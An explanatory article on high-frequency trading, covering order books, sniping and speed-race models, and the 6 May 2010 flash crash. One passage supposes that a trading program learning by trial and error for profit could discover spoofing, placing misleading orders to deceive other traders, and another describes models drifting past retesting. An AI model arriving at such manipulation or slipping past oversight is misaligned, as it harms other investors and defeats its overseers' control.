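# High-frequency trading, sudden market crashes and the control of fast autonomous agents

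## How fast trading systems work, and which harms they can do

High-frequency trading (HFT) is trading by computer programs that react to events in milliseconds or less, trade very often and hold positions only briefly. HFT firms trade mainly with their own money, in shares, futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today), currencies and government bonds. A fast trade took several seconds around 2000, but by 2010 it took milliseconds or sometimes microseconds, too fast for a person to approve each order. People write the programs, set their limits and can switch them off, but the programs otherwise run on their own. This makes HFT the longest-running large-scale case of autonomous agents acting faster than people can supervise them.

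Two disputes have accompanied the growth of high-frequency trading. The first is whether fast programs cause sudden crashes, make them worse, or are merely present when they happen. In one such crash, on 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within the hour. The second dispute is whether the firms' earnings match the value of anything they do for other investors. *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), which Congress required from the staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, gives some support to each side. It concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types of it may aggravate unusual stress. Explaining how both can be true of the same programs requires starting with how an exchange matches buyers and sellers.

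### The order book

Most exchanges keep an order book for each security, which lists the standing offers to buy it (bids) and sell it (asks). *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. Each order has a price, a size and a time of arrival. If *b* is the highest bid and *a* is the lowest ask, the spread is *a* − *b* and the mid price is (*a* + *b*)/2. Anyone who buys at *a* and at once sells at *b* loses the spread, so the spread measures the cost of trading immediately.

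A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept. If nobody on the other side offers that price, the order stays in the order book and may never trade. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against orders already in the book. As Gould and colleagues point out, a limit order to sell at or below the best bid also trades immediately, and researchers then count it as a market order.

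Exchanges commonly rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival, a rule known as price-time priority. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates it with Microsoft shares, for which the best bid was $24.062 and the best ask $24.069. A new bid at $24.062 joins the back of the queue at that price, while a new bid at $24.063 goes ahead of all the existing bids. A trade takes place at the price of the order that was already waiting, which its owner can cancel at any time before the trade.

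These rules explain much of the demand for speed. The first trader to post an order at a new price is first in the queue. A waiting order trades at its own price even when that price is out of date, so its owner has to cancel it before somebody else acts on the news. Traders use the word "sniping" for trading against an outdated order.

A market maker keeps both a bid and an ask in the order book and hopes to earn the spread between them. Gould and colleagues list two risks that the spread has to compensate for, which are holding stock that loses value and trading with people who know more about the stock. Both risks grow when prices move quickly. The obvious defence is to widen the spread, offer fewer shares or leave the market, and a firm without a formal agreement with the exchange is free to do any of these.

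Liquidity, or how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far, therefore depends on decisions that can change in an instant. The economist Albert Kyle, whom the survey follows here, divided it into tightness (the cost of buying and soon reselling), depth (the size of order that moves the price by a given amount) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a random shock). According to *Equity market data for quarter ending June 2026* (2026), from the Australian regulator ASIC, the spread on the 200 most heavily traded securities averaged 11 cents per $100 of shares, and the best bid and ask together held about $718,000. Monthly depth fell from $926,000 in April to $591,000 in May. April also had the widest spread of the three months, so an order book can be deep even when trading is expensive.

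### One sale in two order books

Suppose a stock has bids for 100 shares at 10.00, 200 at 9.99 and 300 at 9.95, and a market order to sell 500 shares arrives. The exchange fills it from the highest bid down, with 100 shares at 10.00, 200 at 9.99 and 200 of the 300 at 9.95. Now suppose most of the bidders near 10.00 have withdrawn, and the same order arrives when the bids are for 20 shares at 10.00, 30 at 9.90 and 450 at 9.00.

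| | Full book | Thin book |
|---|---|---|
| Bids before the sale | 100 at 10.00, 200 at 9.99, 300 at 9.95 | 20 at 10.00, 30 at 9.90, 450 at 9.00 |
| Seller receives | 4,988 | 4,547 |
| Average price | 9.976 | 9.094 |
| Last price | 9.95 | 9.00 |
| Bids after the sale | 100 at 9.95 | none |

The last price falls by half a percent in the full book and by ten percent in the thin one, though the seller behaves identically and nothing has happened to the company. The books hold bids for similar totals, 600 shares in the full one and 500 in the thin one. The drops differ because bids for all 600 shares in the full book are within five cents of the highest bid, compared with only 20 of the 500 in the thin book.

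Gould and colleagues state the general rule as a formula. The bids are added up from the best price downwards, and the new best bid is the price at which the total first exceeds the size of the sale. In the full book the running total is 100, 300, 600, and it exceeds 500 at 9.95. In the thin book it is 20, 50, 500, which never exceeds 500, so the next seller finds no buyer at any price.

If the missing bidders return a minute later and again offer 10.00, the price is back where it began. This is a flash crash, a very large fall that mostly reverses within minutes. A seller who had set a limit of 9.95 would have done better, selling 20 shares at 10.00 and leaving the other 480 in the book as an offer at 9.95. The arithmetic leaves out how other programs respond to a last price of 9.00. Some may buy because the price is low, which ends the fall. Others may be set to sell once the price drops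 below a threshold, and then a second sell order reaches a book that is already empty.

### Execution algorithms, speed and the main strategies

A pension fund with half a million shares to sell faces the thin-book problem even on a calm day. It commonly uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into many small ones and spreads them out so that new bids can arrive in between. Some of these programs sell at an even pace through the day, while others sell in proportion to the volume others are trading. An execution algorithm carries out a decision that a fund manager has already made. It does not need to be fast and is not a form of HFT.

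European law makes the same distinction. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, counts trading as algorithmic whenever a computer sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, which includes the automatic slicing of orders. The category is now so wide that the regulator calls professional trading without algorithms an exception. HFT is a narrow part of it. The legal test in ESMA (2021) requires equipment built to reduce delay, no human intervention in individual orders, and an average of at least two messages per second in one security or four per second across all securities on a trading venue.

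Execution algorithms can also do damage. A program that sells in proportion to volume speeds up whenever volume rises, even if the cause is panic. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), by a study group of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements, warned that execution algorithms might set off self-reinforcing loops during sharp price moves in currency markets. It added that early observations from the Covid-19 turmoil made the danger look less acute than people had thought.

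HFT depends on latency, the delay between an event and the response to it. Latency comes from computing time and the distance signals must travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a computer 20 kilometres from the exchange receives data a tenth of a millisecond later than one in the same building. Exchanges therefore rent out space beside their own machines, an arrangement called co-location. Japan's Financial Services Agency reported in *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) that high-speed traders with co-located computers send about 75% of all order messages on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, while those without them send less than 1%.

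The agency sorts these traders' activity into three strategies and a category for everything else, with definitions in the Japanese edition, *高速取引行為の動向について* (2025). Market making is the business described above. Arbitrage exploits price gaps, either between two markets for the same asset or between securities that normally move together. For example, if a share costs 9.98 on one exchange while somebody bids 10.00 on another, a program buys on the first and sells on the second. This keeps prices in line, but it also passes a shock in one market on to the next within milliseconds. Directional trading bets on where the price will go soon. A program might detect that bids are thinning out faster than asks, or that a string of equal-sized sales suggests an execution algorithm has more to sell.

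In Tokyo shares, directional strategies make up about 45% of high-speed traders' turnover, market making and arbitrage about 15% each, and other strategies the rest. On the Osaka futures exchange, the split is roughly 30% directional, 20% market making, 10% arbitrage and 40% other. Market making is therefore only a minor part of high-speed trading in these figures, although HFT is commonly described as automated market making. The other strategies don't necessarily take liquidity away, because a trader with a directional view can act on it by placing a limit order that others can trade against. In Tokyo, around 90% of high-speed traders' orders are of ordinary types, mostly limit orders. In Osaka, about 85% of their orders are "fill and kill", which trade immediately as far as they can and cancel any remainder, so they leave nothing in the book for slower traders to trade against.

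### How much of trading is high-frequency

Japan's Financial Services Agency publishes the most recent official figures. From January 2024 to June 2025, high-speed traders accounted for between 32% and 37% of the value of share trading in Tokyo each month, and for about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations. Only 55 firms were registered as high-speed traders at the end of that period. In Osaka's futures and options markets, high-speed traders accounted for about 35% to 50% of trading by value and about 99% of new orders.

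European and American figures are older and mostly higher. ESMA collected data from 52 trading venues for 2018 and 2019 and found that HFT made up around 60% of share trading but almost none of bond trading, because bonds trade too rarely to suit it. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) reported estimates of roughly 55% for US shares and noted that US regulators had never defined the term. The Federal Reserve (2020) found that principal trading firms, which trade for their own account and often at high speed, did 61% of the US government bond volume on the electronic platforms where dealers trade with one another.

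The differences between these numbers mean little, because estimates of HFT depend on how it is defined. In an earlier European study, described in WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*, the regulator measured the same market in two ways. HFT made up 24% of value traded when the regulator counted only specialist HFT firms, and 43% when it classified firms by their behaviour in each stock, which brought in the investment banks. Revenue is no better a measure. Finance Magnates' *From Jane Street's $40 Billion to the $193 Futures Evaluation* cites an estimate of $114 billion for non-bank trading firms in 2025, up 45% in a year, but these firms now also run strategies that hold positions for much longer.

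### How autonomous the programs are

All of these programs act without human approval, but they differ in how much of their behaviour people specified in advance. At one end, programs follow fixed rules, such as cancelling all bids in the related shares if the futures price drops by two steps. Many of the fastest programs work this way because a simple rule takes less time to compute. A developer can read and test the rule, but surprises still come from coding errors, untested market conditions and the way other firms' programs respond.

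When a trading strategy is learned, the developer chooses the data and the measure of success, and training produces the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward such as trading profit. Nobody can then tell from reading the code what the program will do in a given situation. ESMA is particularly concerned about drift, where many small recalibrations, each too minor to trigger a test, add up to a program that behaves differently from the one the firm approved. Its briefing recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, and ESMA expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

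Agents built on language models have the widest discretion. They can take a goal in ordinary words, choose which news or company reports to read, and place orders through software tools. They need far longer than a microsecond to decide, so their trading is not high-frequency. But they can still act faster than a person could check their reasoning, and one firm can run many copies.

Some firms require a trader to approve orders before they go out. ESMA still classes this as algorithmic trading, because the computer has chosen the price or the quantity. HFT is too fast for even nominal approval. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, and in that time a program that responds in 100 microseconds can act 2,500 times.

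### Four kinds of harm

Sudden crashes are the harm that can most easily happen without anyone intending it. In the thin-book example, the seller and the market makers, who wanted to avoid a loss, all acted sensibly. Yet the seller received 9% less than the best bid had indicated, and anyone else who had to sell in that minute would have been hurt in the same way. A crash can also start from one firm's mistake. According to ESMA's summary, the EU's trading law lists duplicate and erroneous orders, overloaded exchange systems and overreaction to events among the risks of algorithmic trading, none of which requires a bad motive.

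Slower investors may also pay more on ordinary days. A market maker who expects occasional sniping quotes a wider spread to cover the losses, and everyone then pays that spread, including people who have never traded on news. The sniping firm seeks its own profit and has no interest in the extra cost to a pension fund, which is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Global Trading's *Transforming Japan's Trading Landscape* (2025) reports that large Japanese investors' chief complaint about the Tokyo market is the dominance of high-frequency traders. It compares these traders' 35% share of trading in Tokyo with 17% on Eurex, but Eurex is a derivatives exchange, and a high share does not in itself show that anyone is worse off. Competition among fast market makers can narrow spreads by more than sniping widens them, so the net effect has to be measured.

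The race for speed wastes money, though no firm intends this and no single firm can stop it. A firm that shortens its delay by a microsecond wins trades from its rivals, but once they have all bought the same equipment, the order of arrival is the same as before and the money has been spent. A few respondents to ESMA's consultation added that only the largest firms can afford to keep up, which concentrates risk in a small number of them.

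Manipulation is different because the word normally implies intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. A trader who wants to sell at a good price places large bids just below the market. Other programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their own bids, and the trader sells to them and cancels the large bids. A high cancellation rate is poor evidence of spoofing, since an honest market maker also cancels and replaces both quotes every time the price moves. When a program with fixed rules spoofs, it does so because a person wrote the rules that way. But a program that learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for profit might arrive at the same pattern without its developers having thought of it. A rule against misleading orders that depends on intent is then hard to apply to anyone.

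## Theory: why private profit from speed can differ from public benefit

A trader who learns of a price change a millisecond before everyone else can make money from it, but others may not benefit. The main argument for this predates electronic trading. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will know in due course, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding out something that stays hidden until somebody looks for it, such as whether a useful alloy can exist. His main result is that foreknowledge can be very profitable yet worthless to society as a whole.

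### Early knowledge in a market for corn

Hirshleifer imagined an economy whose only good is corn. Each person has 100 units today and will have 200 next year if the year is good (a 60% chance) or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A claim on one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. The bad-year claim costs more, even though a bad year is less likely, because corn will be so scarce then. Everyone has the same corn, tastes and beliefs, so nobody wants to trade at these prices.

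Suppose one person secretly learns that next year will be good. Her claims on 80 units of bad-year corn are worthless, but nobody else knows this. She can sell them for 40 units of present corn and trade those for claims on 133 more units of good-year corn. She will have 333 units next year instead of 200. The harvest is no bigger, so the extra 133 units come from her neighbours.

If the whole community learns the same thing at the same time, the price of good-year claims rises to 0.5, the price of bad-year claims falls to zero, and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to have it first. Hirshleifer compared spending real resources on such a forecast to mining gold for use as money, since the extra gold only raises prices.

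She can do even better by speculating. If she puts her whole wealth, worth 200 units of present corn, into good-year claims at 0.3 and waits for the news to come out, her wealth rises to 333. Once she has bought, she wants the news to spread. HFT is often defended on the grounds that it brings news into prices faster. This can be true even if the speed isn't worth its cost, because an early trader profits only once the price has caught up.

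The result changes when people can still decide what to produce. A public forecast then lets everyone invest for the right kind of year, and the harvest grows. A secret forecast doesn't lead even its holder to invest this way, since she can keep investing for a bad year she knows won't come and sell the claims to people who haven't seen the forecast. Hirshleifer concluded that with production, people may or may not spend too much on information, depending on how much production improves once the news is public.

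That improvement is hard to find in HFT. A company takes weeks or months to decide on a new factory, so it has no use for a share price that is right a few milliseconds sooner. Yet firms have spent heavily to save milliseconds. *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2012) gives the example of Project Express, a $300 million cable intended to cut the round trip between New York and London from 64.8 to 59.6 milliseconds for a handful of trading firms.

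However, Hirshleifer assumed perfect markets, in which everyone finds a trading partner instantly and at no cost. He acknowledged that when exchange is imperfect, information that improves it might benefit everyone. The best arguments for HFT start from this possibility.

### The sniping model, step by step

Hirshleifer's early trader has private information, whereas HFT firms often react to public news that reaches all of them at practically the same time. It is therefore less obvious why speed should be profitable for them. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains that an exchange processes order-book messages one at a time, so one firm's message comes first even when all the firms learn the news at once.

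In the model, N equally fast HFT firms trade one stock, whose value they can all observe. Investors arrive at a rate of λi per minute, each wanting to buy or sell one share immediately for reasons unrelated to news. The value jumps by an amount J at a rate of λj per minute. One firm acts as market maker and keeps a bid at s/2 below the value and an ask at s/2 above it, so the spread is s. The other N − 1 firms wait for a chance to snipe.

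An investor who buys pays s/2 more than the share is worth, and one who sells gets s/2 less. The market maker therefore earns λi·s/2 per minute from investors.

If the value jumps up by J, and J is larger than s/2, the ask is below the new value and whoever buys at that price gains J − s/2. The market maker sends a message to cancel the ask while the N − 1 snipers each send an order to buy. Each of the N messages is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker cancels in time with probability 1/N and loses J − s/2 with probability (N − 1)/N. A downward jump works the same way with the bid.

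Let L be the total amount at stake in these races per minute:

L = λj · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

L is the number of jumps per minute, times the fraction large enough to snipe, times the average gain from sniping one of those. A sniper wins one race in N and so earns L/N per minute. The market maker earns λi·s/2 − L·(N − 1)/N.

Any firm can switch roles, so the two roles must pay the same. If market making paid better, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the business. If sniping paid better, the market maker would give up quoting and snipe instead. Setting the two incomes equal gives

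λi·s/2 − L·(N − 1)/N = L/N, and therefore λi·s/2 = L.

The spread settles at the point where investors' payments cover everything at stake in the races, regardless of how many firms take part.

Suppose each firm also has to pay c per minute for its speed. New firms enter until a firm's income only just covers this cost, which means L/N = c. Since L equals λi·s/2,

λi·s/2 = N·c.

The left side is everything investors pay and the right side is everything firms spend on speed.

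Suppose that each minute four investors trade and the price jumps once, by 10 cents, and that speed costs each firm 2 cents per minute. The first condition becomes 4·s/2 = 10 − s/2, so the spread is 4 cents. Each investor pays half the spread, for a total of 8 cents per minute. The second condition becomes 8 = 2N, so there are four firms. The market maker collects 8 cents per minute from investors, loses 8 cents in three races out of four, and keeps 2 cents on average. Each of the three snipers wins one race in four and also makes 2 cents on average. All four firms spend their 2 cents on speed, so none makes a net profit.

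| | Spread (cents) | Investors pay per minute (cents) | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Speed costs half as much | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Jumps are 20 cents instead of 10 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Four jumps per minute instead of one | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Halving the cost of speed doubles the number of firms but leaves investors no better or worse off. Racing in microseconds instead of milliseconds makes no difference to them either, because the length of the delay does not appear in the equations. A market maker could not help investors by refusing to pay for speed. It would lose every race, and with losses of 10 − s/2 per minute it would still need a spread of 4 cents to break even.

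In the model's example, investors pay 8 cents per minute for something that does them no good, even though HFT firms make no profit. This also weakens the argument, sometimes made by HFT firms, that their thin margins show they don't overcharge anyone.

The model's results are stark partly because of its assumptions. Sniping is the market maker's only cost besides speed, so the model attributes the entire spread to it. Real market makers also need compensation for holding stock and for trading with people who have done private research, and that part of the spread would remain if sniping stopped. The model also assumes that investors trade however wide the spread is. All its firms are fast, so it compares markets with and without a speed race, rather than HFT with the human market makers of the 1990s. The model shows how the waste can arise, but the amount of waste in real markets has to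 be measured. Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market more than the firms, and propose batch auctions, which execute orders together at short intervals.

### What happens when slower traders leave

High spreads do more damage if they drive investors away, which can happen in a model by Biais and colleagues. Traders in the model value an asset differently, so a trade between the right two people makes both better off. Anyone can pay a cost C to become fast. A fast trader finds a trading partner more often, which benefits both of them. A fast trader also learns news about the asset before others do, which is Hirshleifer's foreknowledge and only moves money from one trader to another.

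Prices have to allow for the chance that the other trader knows more, a problem economists call adverse selection. As the fraction of fast traders grows, that chance rises and everybody gets worse prices, including the traders who are already fast. Slow traders begin to leave the market, and at some point even fast traders pass up trades that would have been worthwhile. Meanwhile, people keep buying speed until the advantage of being fast over being slow has shrunk to C, the cost of becoming fast.

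A firm deciding whether to invest in speed doesn't count the worse prices that other traders will get as a result. Suppose a firm can gain 5 from becoming fast at a cost of 3, and its entry costs each of 40 other traders 0.1. The firm buys the speed because it ends up better off by 2, but the others lose 4 in total, so the group is worse off by 2. This is why investment in speed in the model is never below the best level for society and is often above it.

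A new fast trader can hurt slow traders more than fast ones, so each purchase of speed makes the next more attractive. The same market can then settle with either no fast traders or only fast traders. In an early summary, Biais and colleagues describe waves of investment in which firms buy speed just to keep up with others.

None of this supports a ban on fast trading. In the model in *Equilibrium fast trading* (2015), the published version of the paper by Biais and colleagues, the best arrangement is a single market with a tax on investment in speed. A ban would lose the benefit of finding trading partners faster, and it is worse than running two kinds of market, one open to fast traders and one closed to them. The 2012 version noted that fast firms would move if only one country imposed the tax.

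### How speed can help investors

The argument for speed starts with someone who wants to sell before the right buyer has arrived. Say a share is worth 10.00 to most people. The seller needs cash and values it at 10 cents less than they do, while the buyer, who will arrive in a minute, values it at 10 cents more. A trade between them would create 20 cents of value. But before the buyer arrives, public news will raise or lower the share's value to most people by 50 cents, with equal probability, and the buyer will have seen the news.

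The seller can't watch the news and has to leave an offer standing. If she asks 10.00, she loses money, because the buyer refuses after bad news and accepts after good news, when the share is worth 10.40 to her. The buyer would accept 9.60 in either case, but that is less than she thinks the share is worth on average. Her best choice is to ask 10.60, which the buyer accepts only after good news. After bad news, which comes half the time, they miss a trade that would have benefited them both.

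A fast market maker can ensure that the trade always takes place. He buys from the seller at 10.02, then updates his ask whenever news arrives to keep it 5 cents above the general value. The buyer pays 10.55 after good news or 9.55 after bad news. On average the seller now gains 12 cents instead of 10, the buyer gains 5 instead of nothing, and the market maker earns 3. His speed is productive here because he couldn't afford to offer such good prices if he were unable to withdraw a stale offer in time.

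*Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets* (Jovanovic and Menkveld, 2010) develops this argument formally and shows that it depends on the buyer already knowing the news. If neither investor knows it, there is no problem for the market maker to solve, and his arrival makes investors afraid to leave offers in the book because he might snipe them.

Jovanovic and Menkveld worked out an example of this second case. A buyer and a seller each have a private value for the asset between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If they never traded, the asset would stay with the seller and be worth 0.5 on average.

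| | Trades per asset | Spread | Average value to final owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 0.50 | – | 0.667 |
| Investors trade directly | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Fast middlemen trade with both | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.563 |

With middlemen, the spread halves and the number of trades rises by half, but people are worse off. Each asset that passes through a middleman counts as two trades, and half of the assets that middlemen buy never reach a buyer who wants them. Investors achieve three quarters of the possible gains from trade by themselves, but only three eighths with middlemen. A regulator who looked only at spreads and trading activity would conclude that the market had improved.

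The ranking reverses once the buyer is informed too. Evidence has to settle which case is more realistic. Jovanovic and Menkveld noted that the Dutch shares they studied already had adverse selection before fast middlemen arrived, which favours the case in which those middlemen help. They put the potential gain at up to 30% of the gap between the actual and the best possible outcome. But when they fitted the model to Dutch data in a 2011 version of the paper, they estimated that fast traders' entry had realised only one more percentage point of the possible gains from trade.

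Fast trading also links markets. Many US shares trade in more than 30 places, so a buyer in one may never meet a seller in another. Fast arbitrage firms keep the prices in line, so an investor who can reach only one exchange gets a price close to the best available anywhere. Without these firms, each investor would have to search for the best price or pay a broker to do so.

Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, showed why speed can narrow spreads even when some fast firms snipe. In their model, some investors do costly research to learn what a company is worth. Suppose one of them learns that a share is worth $10.10 while a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 on each of three exchanges. She sends orders to all three, but random delays make them arrive at different times. If they all arrive before the market maker can cancel his offers,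 she makes $300 at his expense. If he is fast enough to notice the first trade and cancel the other two offers, he loses only $100. He can then quote a narrower spread, which benefits everyone who trades without special information.

But the researcher now makes only $100, and if her research costs $200, she won't do it again. Faster trading in this model therefore gives investors narrower spreads but makes prices less informative about what companies are worth. Snipers cause a further loss when they see two trades and buy the remaining shares before she or the market maker can act, because they then profit from research they did not do. Baldauf and Mollner traced the market's inefficiency to this sniping rather than to the cancellations, so a market can keep the narrower spreads without the sniping.

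Snipers profit from what Hirshleifer called foreknowledge, and this reduces the income from research that is closer to what he called discovery. But he also argued that people can do too much research when they can trade on the results, so less research isn't necessarily a loss. Economists have not settled the question. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) noted that policy proposals range from subsidising people to acquire information to taxing trades based on it, and that the effects on welfare are largely unexplored.

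### When a faster exchange makes things worse

A market maker gains from being faster than snipers, but an exchange that upgrades its own computers speeds up both. Menkveld and Zoican (2014) modelled such an upgrade in *Need for Speed?*. In their model, HFT firms act at regular moments, and a faster exchange shortens the time between them. Fewer ordinary investors arrive in each shorter interval, while the firms still compete to trade on every piece of news. A market maker is therefore more likely to trade with a sniper and less likely to trade with an investor, and widens the spread to cover the added losses.

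The 2014 version assumed that firms don't mind risk, and in it faster exchanges always reduced liquidity. Menkveld and Zoican softened this conclusion in 2016 with a model in which firms dislike risk. A market maker who has just traded holds shares that may lose value before he can adjust his offers. A faster exchange shortens the time he is exposed to this risk, which tends to improve liquidity. Spreads may therefore widen or narrow, depending on how often news arrives compared with ordinary investors and how strongly firms dislike risk.

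An upgrade in February 2010, when the Nordic exchanges of Nasdaq OMX cut their latency from 2.5 to 0.25 milliseconds, offers a partial test. Menkveld and Zoican found that fast market makers' losses to better-informed traders rose from 0.39 to about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the price, and that the spread they charged rose by 32%. The wider spread did not make up for the extra losses, so their gross profit on each trade fell. The exchanges introduced co-location at the same time, so the faster matching computers may not have caused all of these changes. An earlier study of the German exchange, which Menkveld and Zoican cite, found that an upgrade had no detectable effect on spreads for most shares and that spreads narrowed for the smallest.

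These results fit the broader evidence in favour of computerised trading if early improvements in speed are worth more than later ones. Replacing a person who takes seconds to update a price with a program that takes milliseconds saves labour and prevents many losses on stale offers. Going from 2.5 to 0.25 milliseconds saves no labour, and an investor who reacts in a quarter of a second can't notice the difference. Somebody can therefore accept all of Jovanovic and Menkveld's claims about the benefits of fast market makers and still regard today's spending to save microseconds as a waste.

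### Why a market can crash without bad news

The theories so far explain who pays for speed on an ordinary day. In the sniping model, a market maker is always present, so prices move only when the asset's value does. A theory of flash crashes must also explain why buyers are missing. Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang offered an explanation in *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (2008) that does not depend on fast trading.

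In one model of sudden price falls, being in the market all the time takes resources. Market makers need capital, staff and equipment, and other traders have to spend time and attention following prices. For every amount that some traders want to sell, others would be willing to buy the same amount, so if everyone were present, the sales would not move the price. But each trader decides separately whether taking part is worth it. Potential sellers have more to gain from it than potential buyers, because the risk of being stuck with shares later makes everyone less keen to hold them. More sellers than buyers therefore arrive, and the market makers have to absorb the difference. The price can fall sharply even though nothing has happened to the companies or the economy.

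Market makers could prevent this by keeping enough capacity for the largest sale, but they would lose money doing so. Suppose it costs a firm $1 a day to stand ready to buy another 1,000 shares, and a sale large enough to need them comes on one day in 500. To break even, the firm has to earn $500 on those shares when that day comes, so it will provide the capacity only if it expects to buy them for at least 50 cents less than they are worth. If the sale comes on one day in 5,000, the discount has to be $5, so firms have a reason to prepare for rarer sales only if they expect the price to fall further.

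It isn't necessarily better for market makers to hold more capacity, because idle capital has a cost for society too. Some rare price falls may do less harm than keeping capital ready for them at all times. The case for intervention is stronger if a crash also harms people who had no part in deciding how much capacity to hold, for instance by triggering forced sales elsewhere.

Fast trading could increase or reduce this kind of fragility. Computers make it cheaper to be present in many markets at once, which should increase capacity. But sniping makes a standing offer more expensive when prices are unstable. In the sniping example, the spread rises from 4 to 10 cents when jumps become four times as frequent. If the wider spread then keeps three of the four investors away, the market maker has to recover the same kind of losses from a quarter of the customers, and the spread rises to 16 cents.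 Buyers and sellers therefore have reason to wait when each other's presence would help the most.

### Observations that would separate the theories

All of these mechanisms could operate in the same market, so researchers have to measure how much each one matters. Spreads are the most common measure but one of the weakest for this purpose. In Jovanovic and Menkveld's unfavourable example, spreads halve as people become worse off, and in Baldauf and Mollner's model, they narrow while research declines. A better measure is the total cost to investors of trying to make the trades they wanted, including the cost of trades that fell through but excluding the extra trades that middlemen add.

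An exchange's message records contain evidence of sniping that ordinary trade data do not. If Budish and colleagues are right, public news should set off bursts of nearly simultaneous messages in which one firm wins and several others, including market makers trying to cancel their quotes, arrive too late. Cheaper speed should also attract more firms without narrowing the spread. If instead speed mainly helps market makers protect themselves, spreads should narrow when market makers get faster, and should narrow most when an exchange speeds up cancellations but not the orders that might snipe their quotes.

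Exchange upgrades are useful tests because they change speed on a known date. Menkveld and Zoican's later model implies that the effect should differ between shares, depending on how often news arrives relative to how often ordinary investors come to trade. An average over all shares could therefore show no effect even if an upgrade helped some investors and hurt others. Testing for lost research would mean looking beyond trading costs to whether share prices predict companies' future earnings less accurately as HFT grows.

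The timing of news and the behaviour of buyers matter more for crashes than the spread on a normal day. If a price falls because market makers cannot hold all that is being sold, the fall should follow a large sale without bad news, be deeper when the sale is larger relative to what they can hold, and reverse when new buyers arrive. Such falls should also occur in slow markets with human market makers. If fast trading adds to the danger, markets with more of it should fall further after sales of the same size, and trading records should show fast firms withdrawing their bids or selling along with everyone else before the price reaches its lowest point.

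## The crash of 6 May 2010, reconstructed from trading records

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m. they dropped by another 5 to 6% within minutes, with no further news to explain it, and then rose again almost as fast. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Regulators could see every trade in that market and the accounts on both sides, which makes the crash a good case for testing theories of sudden price falls.

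The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC. The most detailed academic study is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and two other economists, all four of whom had worked for the CFTC. The two accounts are not independent, because the staffs drew partly on an early version of the economists' work.

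### A sale paced by volume

By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, bids in the E-mini's order book had fallen from almost $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 (which the 2017 paper mislabels as Central time), the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against further falls. It set its execution algorithm to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

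Only two sales of this size had taken place in the E-mini in the previous twelve months. The same company made one of them, combining manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time, and needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the sale took about 20 minutes. The prices below come from the 2011 version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

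| Eastern time | Event | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's algorithm starts to sell | 1,127.75 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%, and HFT firms sell about 2,000 contracts | – |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | HFT firms trade 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other | – |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading | 1,056.00 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | 1,056.75 |
| About 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes | – |
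| 3:06:00 | The price has almost recovered | 1,123.75 |

According to CME Group figures, about 14,800 contracts a minute changed hands between 2:30 and 2:35, and 49,500 a minute between 2:40 and 2:45. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of volume, so its target rose from about 1,300 contracts a minute to about 4,500. But part of the extra volume came from traders reselling contracts the algorithm had just sold. A contract that three traders buy in turn adds three to the volume, even if none of them wants to keep it.

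The strength of this feedback depended on how much trading followed each contract the algorithm sold. If each sale led to m contracts of trading in total, one extra contract sold would add 0.09m contracts to the algorithm's sales in the next minute. The feedback would die out if m were below about 11, because each round would be smaller than the last, while above 11 the sales would keep growing until the order was complete. Long-term sellers sold about 94,000 contracts during the fall, according to the 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Total volume was roughly 450,000, or about five contracts of trading for each one they sold. On this rough estimate, the feedback increased the selling but was too weak to keep growing on its own.

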